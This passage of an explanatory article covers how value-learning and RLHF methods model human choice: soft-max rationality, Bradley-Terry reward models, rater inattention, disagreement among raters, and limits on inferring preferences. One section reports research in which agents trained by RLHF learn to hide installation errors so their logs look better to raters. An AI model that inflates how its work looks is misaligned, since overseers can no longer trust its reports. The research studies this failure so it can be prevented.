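They then prove a reassuring result under an extra condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the inferred value moves away from the one that fits best, the fit has to get worse at a minimum rate, given by a number c. The average squared error in the inferred value is then at most (2/c) × the KL divergence. With unlimited data, this takes two steps:

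1. The true value fits the data worse than the best-fitting value does, but the difference in average log-probability can't exceed the KL divergence, because that is how far the model with the true value falls short of a perfect prediction.
2. By log-concavity, a value that is wrong by an amount e fits worse by at least c × e²/2. So c × e²/2 is at most the KL divergence, which gives the limit.

The strength of this guarantee depends on c. For example, suppose a soft-max observer with β = 1 wants to know how much Maria prefers tea to coffee, and its model has a KL divergence of 0.001. If the observer knows that the answer lies between −3 and 3, c is about 0.045, and the estimate can be wrong by at most 0.21. If the range is −10 to 10, c falls to about 0.000045 and the limit rises to 6.6. Mistakes are so rare at the ends of the wider range that very different preferences produce almost the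 same behaviour.

The condition can also fail entirely, as in Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's example of a small grid where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate call the condition "rather opaque" and object that nobody has established whether it holds in typical cases.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the effects of their actions or were still learning the task. In each case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the pad was, starting from a model of a nearly perfect player. Its estimate steadily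 improved as the researchers blended this model with one based on the real players.

This experiment is weaker evidence about real people than it may seem. The researchers trained a program to imitate the 10 players and used it as the demonstrator, so the final model matched the demonstrator exactly. They also improved the model along a single path, from nearly perfect play to the imitation, so they didn't test what happens when a designer adds the wrong bias, which could move the model away from real behaviour.

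The two groups' results are compatible because the observer has to learn different things in each. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan assume that only one value fits the data best, and in their experiments the observer had to infer a single number. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, so large rewards and costs can cancel out. In the course example, suppose the AI already knows that the cost is 8 and has to infer only the benefit. With the wrong γ of 0.91, it infers a benefit of 9 ÷ 0.91, or about 9.9, close to the true value of 10. The same error in γ could reverse Dana's preference when both numbers were unknown, but here it changes the answer by only about 1%.

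A slightly wrong model of a person does little harm when the AI already knows most of what the person values, but it can do a lot of harm when the AI knows very little. Unfortunately, people need value learning most in the second case.

### Overestimating rationality

A wrong β is harmless with unlimited data, but real observers often have only a few choices to learn from. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that assuming too high a β with so little data can make the inferred values badly wrong.

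Suppose an observer thinks Maria is equally likely to prefer tea by 1 unit of utility or coffee by 1 unit. She prefers tea, but she is distracted and her β is 0.5, so she picks tea 62% of the time. Over five choices, she has a 28% chance of picking coffee more often than tea. Suppose she picks coffee three times and tea twice. Under soft-max, each coffee multiplies the odds that she prefers coffee by exp(β), and each tea divides them by the same amount, so the final odds are exp(β) to 1 in favor of coffee. An observer who assumes the correct β of 0.5 is then 62% confident that she prefers coffee, while one who assumes β = 5 is 99.3% confident.

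Both observers think coffee is more likely to be her favourite, but they may act differently. Suppose they could buy a coffee machine that would be worth 1 to her if she prefers coffee and −3 if she prefers tea. Buying it makes sense only if she is more than 75% likely to prefer coffee. The first observer waits for more evidence. The second buys the machine, although its expected value to her is about −0.5 when her choices are interpreted correctly.

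Underestimating β usually does less harm than overestimating it. If Maria's β is really 5, she will almost certainly pick tea all five times. An observer who assumes β = 0.5 will then be 92% confident that she prefers tea, which is lower than it should be but enough for most decisions. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side.

In a test using simulated grids, the observer saw only five pieces of feedback. In one condition, the observer assumed β = 1. In another, it first estimated β from feedback the person gave while pursuing a known reward function. When the person's choices were very noisy, using the estimated β led to much better inferences, almost as good as those made with the true β.

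Estimating β also improved inferences about some simulated people who didn't follow soft-max. It helped with short-sighted people and with people who judged an experience by its most intense moment, but not with optimists. This may be because the best-fitting β was similar across reward functions for a short-sighted person but varied for an optimist. Even where estimating β helped, the observer often did much worse than one that knew the person's bias.

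In the example of the short-sighted walker on the ice, lowering β from 10 to 1 reduces the observer's log loss from 32.5 to 5.6, which is still worse than the 3.2 it would get by ignoring the walk. A lower β makes the observer less confident in the wrong conclusion but doesn't lead it to the right one.

Comparisons and demonstrations may also need different values of β. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to compare routes and to demonstrate them with deliberately slippery controls. The participants made almost no mistakes in the comparisons, so estimating β made little difference to what the observer learned from them. Estimating β did improve what the observer learned from the demonstrations. The benefit was especially large when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. An observer that uses a default β of 1 for both may keep asking for demonstrations that the person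 is bad at giving.

Even when demonstrations and comparisons have the same β, which one reveals more about a person's values depends on how large β is. In one study's simulations, demonstrations revealed more when people were highly rational (high β), because a demonstration is a choice among a huge number of possible routes. Comparisons revealed more when people were very noisy (low β). A noisy person choosing among so many routes will often pick one that reveals little about their values, while a well-chosen comparison leaves out the uninformative options.

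The estimates of β depended on people pursuing a reward function that the researchers gave them. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult outside the laboratory. Seven participants are also too few to show how much β varies between people.

### Options the person never had

An observer can have the right β and choice rule and still be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because it is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

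Suppose the robot is initially 90% confident that the shopper wants good value. If they do, the cheap packet is better for them by 2; if they don't, the flashy one is better by 2. If the robot assumes soft-max with β = 1 and thinks the shopper saw both packets, one purchase of the flashy packet lowers its confidence to 55%, and three lower it to 2%. If it knew that the shopper had noticed only the flashy packet, its confidence would stay at 90%, because buying the only packet they noticed gives no evidence about what they want.

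Freedman and colleagues sorted errors about which options a person has by whether the real options include the best one, and by whether the robot assumes too few options, too many, or a set that only partly overlaps with the real one. They simulated 24 cases of each type, using routes across grids with patches of lava. In more than half of them, the error didn't make the robot's behaviour worse, because the robot's belief didn't change enough to affect its actions.

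They also prove that some errors do no harm on average. Suppose the person would pick the same option from the real set of options as from the set the robot assumes. If swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain, and each arrangement is as likely as its reverse, the gains and losses cancel. But this doesn't help a designer who always assumes that people notice every option, because that error goes in only one direction.

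The greatest harm came when the person lacked the best option and the robot also left out some of the options that the person had rejected. Suppose Alice takes a long, bumpy road because the only other road she knows is even worse. The robot doesn't know about the worse road, but it knows about several short, smooth ones and assumes that she does too. Her choice is the worst of the options the robot considers, so it concludes that she likes long, bumpy journeys. If the robot had also known about the worse road, the fact that she avoided it would have been some evidence against that conclusion.

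Misunderstanding a single word can have a similar effect. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the square marked "goal", because people tend to think of a goal as the place to finish. All of these routes crossed lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava, so it badly misjudged what they wanted.

Designers still have to assume which options a person was choosing from. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models a demonstration as a choice among all possible paths, and a correction as a choice among all possible changes to the robot's path. Someone who grabs a robot's arm to save a cup has probably considered only one or two changes.

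## What does the soft-max assumption do in the training of language models?

Developers of language models use the soft-max rule to turn people's choices between answers into rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that accounts for these choices. This training assumes that the raters' choices depend on the scores through the two-option form of soft-max, known here as the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that score highly.

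### From votes to rewards

Write r(a) for the reward model's score for answer a. The Bradley–Terry model gives

P(a over b) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible by reducing a loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Training on each comparison raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, with a bigger adjustment when the choice is more surprising. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences. The formula needs no β because the scale of the scores includes it.

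In the next stage, developers train the language model to maximise

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

The penalty, whose weight is λ, keeps the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. At the best compromise, the probability of each answer is proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward ÷ λ)

Ortega and Stocker used the same formula for people with habits. Here the starting model supplies the habits.

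Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives λ × g(a), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt, where g(a) is the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its starting probability. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(a over b) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λ × (g(a) − g(b))))

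The loss is again −ln of the probability of the observed choice, but training now adjusts the language model directly. For example, if raters pick A over B 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1, and if λ is 0.5, training should multiply the odds of A against B by e², or about 7.4. Papers on DPO usually write λ as β, but this β is the weight of the penalty and doesn't measure how rational the raters are.

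DPO can overfit when the data contain no disagreement. If every rater picks A over B, only an infinite reward gap between the two fits the data perfectly, so the loss keeps pushing the probability of B towards zero whatever λ is. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite earlier warnings about this problem.

### What the formula assumes about raters

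Sun and colleagues also describe what the formula requires of raters. Every answer has a fixed true utility, which each rater sees with a personal bias. The rater picks whichever answer seems better. The difference between a rater's biases towards two answers follows the same logistic distribution, which is bell-like, for every pair.

The soft-max model assumes that all raters share one utility function and one β, and that the chance of a wrong choice depends only on the reward gap. Nobody can check this by counting votes on each pair, because an answer usually appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to generalise from similar answers. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, has collected over 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can still learn the true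 rewards from sparse data, up to a constant, but their proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

The formula was still standard in 2026. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes it as the typical choice in RLHF, and Horter and colleagues describe a fixed β as typical too. But researchers increasingly treat the formula as a simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls it "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a model that gives each answer a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. Developers don't need to model a rater when they check answers automatically, as they can in much of mathematics and programming.

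### Flaws that raters miss

Suppose two jokes are equally funny, and raters split evenly between them. Now suppose two answers recommend different doses of a drug, one of them dangerous. Raters who don't look up the doses may also split evenly. A Bradley–Terry reward model will give the two answers the same score, just as it does the two jokes.

Xing represents the difference with an attention multiplier for each pair:

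ln(odds of choosing a over b) = default + attention × true reward gap

The default covers influences such as the order of the answers or a liking for a familiar format. With no default, a gap of 0.1 at attention 1 and a gap of 10 at attention 0.01 both produce a 52.5% majority. Xing takes the idea from rational inattention, the theory behind Matějka and McKay's derivation of soft-max, but acknowledges that the theory motivates this formula without strictly implying it.

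If raters' attention were the same for every pair, it would only rescale the rewards. When it varies, the reward model can rank answers wrongly even though most raters pick the better answer in each pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. C's flaw might be obvious next to B, which covers the same point, but easy to miss next to A.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Votes for the better answer |
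|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

No set of scores fits these votes exactly. The gap between A and C should equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, which is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, but the gap calculated from direct votes between A and C is 0.4. If all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives B about 1.1, A about 1.0 and C 0. B scores highest because it wins 64% of its comparisons, while A wins 60%.

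Collecting more votes increases the reward model's confidence in this wrong ranking. Xing also proves that votes alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults, because any set of rewards can fit any votes with suitable defaults. If raters consistently favour a certain style, the Bradley–Terry model may fit perfectly while counting that style as part of the reward, which makes the default undetectable in the data.

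Even with no defaults and known attention, inattentive votes contain very little information. To find out whether one answer is better or worse than another by 1, with at most a 5% chance of error, a developer needs at least 324 votes if attention is 0.1 and at least 32,400 if it is 0.01. An even split among raters may mean only that nobody noticed the difference, yet developers looking for informative comparisons often choose pairs that split raters evenly.

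Xing looked for inconsistent gaps in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. No set of scores could reproduce about 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008), so the Bradley–Terry model fits these votes imperfectly but not badly. Uneven attention may not be the cause, because the votes combine many prompts and voters, which can produce the same pattern.

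### Raters who see only part of what happened

Sometimes raters can't see a flaw, however closely they look. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled raters who judge an AI agent from a log of its work. These raters form a belief about what happened and apply the soft-max rule to the expected reward under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the raters saw everything, so it rewards the agent for how good its work looks to them.

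In one of their examples, an agent has to install software and can suppress error messages. If the log shows nothing, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose a success is worth 5 to the user, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to fix, and skipping the installation 0. The installation succeeds 60% of the time, and success always shows up in the log. When the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure.

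| What the agent does | Real average value | Average value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs, with errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Installs, with errors hidden | 0.6 | 2.8 |

With enough feedback, RLHF will teach this agent to hide errors. The rater's random mistakes don't cause this, so a higher β wouldn't prevent it. Leaving errors visible would be the better strategy for the agent only if the rater thought that at least 83% of silent logs concealed a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on their own version of this example, the behaviour switched at the threshold they had calculated.

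They call this failure deceptive inflation. Its counterpart is overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices too much to make good work visible. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting detailing last week's work when 15 minutes would do, leaving no time to discuss what comes next. They prove that if what a rater sees is fully determined by what happened, an agent that is optimal under the learned reward but not under the true one must show at least one of these failures. The result also applies to DPO.

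A developer who knew what raters believe could build those beliefs into the human model. In four tests with simulated raters, doing this produced the best behaviour in three cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no feedback can reveal how much the user values an installation without suppression over one with it, or the reverse.

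Lang and colleagues also prove that when no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. But beliefs differ between raters, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex task. Beliefs also become outdated as the agent trains. Once it has learned to hide errors, every silent log in the example conceals a failure, but the rater still assumes that 90% of them don't.

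### Raters who disagree

Developers usually fit one reward model to the combined votes of many raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer answer B by 10. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units.

If the raters choose perfectly, A gets 60% of the votes and the higher score. If they follow soft-max with β = 1, A's supporters vote for it only 73% of the time, while B's supporters almost never make a mistake. A then gets 0.6 × 0.73, or about 44% of the votes, and B gets the higher score. Raters make fewer mistakes when they feel more strongly, so noisy votes reflect the strength of their preferences and can produce a better result than perfect ones.

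| Raters' β | Votes for A | Inferred difference, for an observer who knows β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | B better by 3.1 |
| 1 | 44% | B better by 0.25 |
| 3 | 57% | A better by 0.1 |
| Infinite (perfect choice) | 60% | A better, by an unknown amount |

At β = 0.1, the soft-max curve is nearly straight over this range, so each group's effect on the vote is roughly proportional to the strength of its preference. At β = 1, the curve is nearly flat once the gap reaches 10, so the vote would hardly change even if B's supporters preferred it by 1,000. If the majority prefers A by 1 at this β, a minority of less than about 32% will lose however strongly it prefers B.

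*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their votes leads the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts students who need the money.

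Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's income. They prove that when all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This is why B came first in Xing's example. Borda count ranks answers by average utility if raters' disagreements about each answer are independent and follow the same suitable distribution, such as a normal one. But in general, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. Borda count also gives raters a reason to vote dishonestly, for instance by marking down a strong rival to their favourite answer.

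They propose giving each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, raters' scores for answer a follow a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), so that

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) ÷ √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

This is a probit rule, but the normal distribution represents disagreement in the data. This disagreement doesn't shrink as the data grow, unlike an AI's uncertainty about a single utility function.

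To test the method, they used a dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They then measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher when a prompt was designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of judgement did so 25% of the time. A second version of their method, which uses a set of possible scores instead of a normal curve, did so 32% of the time when they ranked answers by average score, and 13% when they used a pessimistic score near the bottom of each distribution. This version's accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts was 66%, against 68% for the standard model.

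Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility the pooling of raters can cost. In their model, each user follows soft-max with the same β but has a different utility function, with values between 0 and 1. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by what a training method achieves. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

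(β ÷ 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) ÷ (1 − exp(−β))

which is 1.08 for β = 1 and about 5 for β = 10. To see why, suppose 9% of users get a utility of 1 from A and nothing from B, while the other 91% get 0.02 from B and nothing from A. With β = 10, the votes split almost evenly, although A is worth about five times as much as B on average.

RLHF can do worse than this limit. When the language model can move any distance from its starting point, RLHF's distortion can reach at least about β for large β, which is twice the unavoidable amount. It never exceeds the square of the formula above. When the model has to stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This happens if almost all comparisons involve an answer that the starting model hardly ever produces. The reward model then scores the other answers by how they do against that one, and may rank them badly against each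 other.

Such cases may be rare in practice. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when answers appear in the comparison data in the same proportions as in the starting model's output. A reply to their paper, listed in the bibliography of *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), is subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

### Changing β from one comparison to the next

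Pooling and inattention are hard to correct because misleading votes can't be identified from the votes alone. Horter and colleagues add information from a second language model, which acts as a judge, and lower β for the choices it rates as likely to be biased.

Suppose four raters compare a correct answer with a tempting wrong one, and three pick the wrong one. With β = 1 for everyone, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the judge's verdicts lead to a β of 0.02 for the three biased choices and 0.98 for the other, the three biased choices have little effect on the fit, and the correct answer comes out ahead by about 3.5.

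Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions designed to elicit biases such as anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one receives. Their simulated raters made three biased choices for every unbiased one. The larger dataset had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases.

| Language model | Unbiased answers on the larger dataset |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 42% |
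| Trained with the same β for every choice | under 2% |
| Trained with β adjusted for bias | 68% |

The adjusted method still reached 54% when there were five biased choices for every unbiased one. It reached 83% when there were equal numbers of each, compared with 48% for a fixed β. It scored 49% on the smaller dataset, against 9–10% for the alternatives, but that test had only 21 questions.

The method's success depends on how well the judge detects biases. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The improvement therefore comes from information about biases that the judge already has. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that discounting people's choices risks paternalism, but they argue that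 it is justified for biases that psychologists have long studied. That argument is weaker outside the laboratory, where the judge might classify an unusual preference as a bias.

### Rival models of preference

W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge behaviour by its regret, meaning how much worse it is than the best the agent could have done, rather than by the reward it collects. Suppose a robot starts five steps from its goal and each step costs 1. One clip shows it taking a step towards the goal, and another shows a step away. Both clips contain a reward of −1, so a Bradley–Terry model based on the rewards in the clips predicts an even split. The step towards the goal has a regret of 0, while the step away has a regret of 2 because it leaves the robot six steps from the goal instead of four. Soft-max over regret with β = 1 predicts that 88% of raters will pick the step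 towards the goal.

The reward and regret models make the same prediction about two complete answers to the same prompt. The best possible answer is the same for both, so they differ in regret by as much as they differ in reward. The models' predictions can differ when the conversation continues, because a clarifying question may have little value in itself but make a much better final answer possible.

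Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from single answers that people have marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. As Sun and colleagues note, it is based on prospect theory. It treats an answer as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, with value levelling off further from that point. Designers can give good and bad answers different weights. KTO leaves out prospect theory's distortion of probabilities. It uses the theory to decide what the language model should maximise rather than to correct raters' mistakes.

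Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a single reward, so it can handle preferences that form a cycle. It predicts how often raters would choose one answer over another, then searches for a language model whose answers win at least half the time on average against those of any other model within the allowed distance from the starting point. If two thirds of raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the resulting model produces each answer a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the formula above, so no method can guarantee a better worst case when each user makes one comparison.

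Nash learning still depends on the votes. In the example with the 60% and 40% groups, it would choose A whenever A gets most of the votes, just as RLHF does. Xing makes a similar point about attention. A method that allows cycles can describe the votes accurately without revealing the flaws that raters missed.

### Is the right ranking enough?

Sun and colleagues defend the Bradley–Terry model by arguing that its probabilities don't need to be correct. To choose the best of several answers, a reward model only has to rank them correctly. Doubling every score, or stretching the top of the scale, doesn't change which answer comes first. They show that a simple classifier can also rank the answers, by predicting for each one separately whether it will win its comparison.

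This defence works if raters differ from the soft-max rule only in the shape of their error curve. Sun and colleagues assume that raters are right at least half the time, and more often when the reward gap is larger. Soft-max and probit raters both fit this assumption. The raters in Xing's example don't, because they are right 60% of the time about one pair of answers and 88% of the time about another, though the reward gap is 1 in both. Lang's raters don't either, because they tend to choose the wrong answer when a failure doesn't appear in the log. The defence also fails when raters want different things, because there is no single correct ranking to recover.

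Even a correct ranking may not be enough for RLHF, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the result depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a starting model gives answer A 1% of the time and answer B 99% of the time, and λ is 1. If the reward model scores A higher by 2, training raises A's share to about 7%. If it scores A higher by 6, the ranking is the same, but A's share rises to about 80%. Developers can adjust λ to correct for gaps that are all too small or too large by the same factor, but not for scores that exaggerate some gaps and understate others.

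The size of the gaps also matters when an agent chooses between a safe action and a gamble, as in the earlier example of Maria's coffee and the faulty tea machine.

### What language models assume about people

A language model also learns an implicit model of people from its training data. This affects how it interprets what users want, and may affect training too, since developers sometimes use language models as raters. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this implicit model by asking five language models to predict people's choices between gambles in the choices13k dataset.

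When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the highest expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but mostly no more accurate, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to the human participants' choices.

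Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, inferring what someone likes from what they chose. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. But people also tend to assume that others are more rational than they really are, so this isn't strong evidence that the inferences were correct. If raters share this assumption, they may approve of an assistant that misreads its users in the same way.

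Newer tests had similar results. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) had language models play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds. With two thirds, if the others choose at random, their average will be about 50 and the best reply is about 33. If the others all choose 33, the best reply is 22, and perfectly rational players who expect each other to be perfectly rational all choose 0. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* explains that the models often lost because they played as if their opponents were more logical than they were. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

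Language models can also make errors other than overestimating people's rationality. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), GPT-4o was told that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. It inferred every time that they preferred the first currency, although they may simply have wanted the larger number.

How a language model itself chooses is a separate question that matters when the model acts as a rater. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models' choices were consistent with maximising a utility function, although context shifted those choices. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like responses in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational responses in tasks about beliefs. An AI rater may therefore avoid some human errors of judgement but still reproduce human biases in preferences.

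## Can the model of mistakes be learned instead of assumed?

Every method so far has relied on a human model that its designers chose, or on someone's judgement about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI can't learn both what people want and how they go wrong from behaviour alone, however much data it has, because any behaviour is compatible with any set of values. The AI also needs some assumption about people that it can't get by watching them.

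### Three explanations for a cup of tea

Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour using a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner is whatever turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases, so it serves as the human model. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

Suppose Maria picks tea over coffee every morning. At least three pairs fit.

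| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What an AI should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (takes the better drink) | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational (takes the worse drink) | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Copying (takes tea whatever the rewards are) | 0 | 0 | Either |

The anti-rational planner resembles the utility-minimising human in Wängberg's version of the off-switch game. The copying planner ignores the rewards, so it would fit just as well if Maria loved coffee. This construction by itself proves the theorem, because for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour.

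Suppose an observer considers only four planners: rational, anti-rational, always tea and always coffee. The observer thinks they are equally likely and gives a 50% chance that Maria prefers tea to coffee. Of the eight combinations of planner and preference, four lead her to take tea. She prefers tea in two of these and coffee in the other two, so seeing her take tea leaves the observer's belief at 50%. Seeing her take tea every day for a year wouldn't help, because the same four combinations predict tea every day.

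Now suppose the observer starts out 70% confident that Maria is rational and gives each of the other planners 10%. Seeing her choose tea once then raises its belief that she prefers tea to 80%. It learns about her preference only because it considers her more likely to be rational than anti-rational.

An AI that makes no such assumption can't guarantee a small loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin to choose between tea and coffee loses exactly half in the worst case, so no other strategy has a better worst case.

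This problem is worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which remains even when the choice rule is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of reward functions that all lead to the same behaviour. For example, suppose a driver gains 5 on entering a town and loses 5 on leaving it. Without discounting, passing through the town adds nothing to the total, so the driver's route doesn't change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that experiments could resolve such ambiguities by showing how people's behaviour changes in different environments. But these experiments couldn't distinguish a rational Maria from an anti-rational one with reversed rewards, because the two would behave the same way in every environment.

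### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. The idea that Maria is anti-rational seems like the kind of contrived theory this rule should eliminate.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then argue as follows:

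1. Anyone who has a program for a pair that fits Maria's behaviour can run the planner on the reward function to get the behaviour. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Starting from the shortest program for the behaviour, a few extra instructions give the copying planner with zero rewards. A few others give a Maria who gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and who always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
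3. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.

Neither pair is useful to an AI meant to help people. If Maria walks to the bus stop every morning, the second pair implies that she likes each step for its own sake and doesn't care about getting to work. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a soft-max version that fits any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it.

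Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the anti-rational Maria either. A programmer can reverse the correct pair by replacing "largest" with "smallest" and writing gains as losses, which might add a few bits to the program or none. If it added 10 bits, a prior that halves with each extra bit would favour the original by about 1,000 to 1. But that advantage would come from the choice of programming language, and another language might favour the reversed pair.

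These results hold for any programming language that can express the extra steps briefly. They don't establish that the correct pair is more complicated than the useless ones, a claim Armstrong and Mindermann defend only informally. They argue that the correct pair has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that behaviour doesn't determine what counts as a mistake, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals sometimes change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

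However, a complicated pair can still be the simplest way to generate someone's behaviour. The shortest description of all the moves a chess program would make is probably the program itself, which has one part that scores positions and another that searches for good moves. A list of its replies to every position would be far longer. If human behaviour also came from distinct wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, a search for short programs might find both. Armstrong and Mindermann haven't ruled this out. But human brains may not divide so neatly, and someone would still have to identify which part of the program contains the wants.

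### Would it help to look inside the brain?

Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only if he holds two particular cards. He is playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and has calculated that Bob is unlikely to have those cards. Or perhaps she is in love with him, has concluded from his confidence that he does have them, and wants to flatter him by letting him win. She takes the same action in both cases, but her reward functions are exact opposites.

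If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether the program estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if we knew what its parts meant. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else, and neurons don't have names. In an exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't be enough without a function that translates its state into beliefs, preferences and biases.

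Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 post, "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". In the "easy" version, we have a complete table of the person's behaviour. He expects ordinary progress in AI to lead to good predictions of human behaviour anyway, so he is interested in what else we would need. He thinks describing how people fall short of their goals is probably no easier than describing all of their behaviour.

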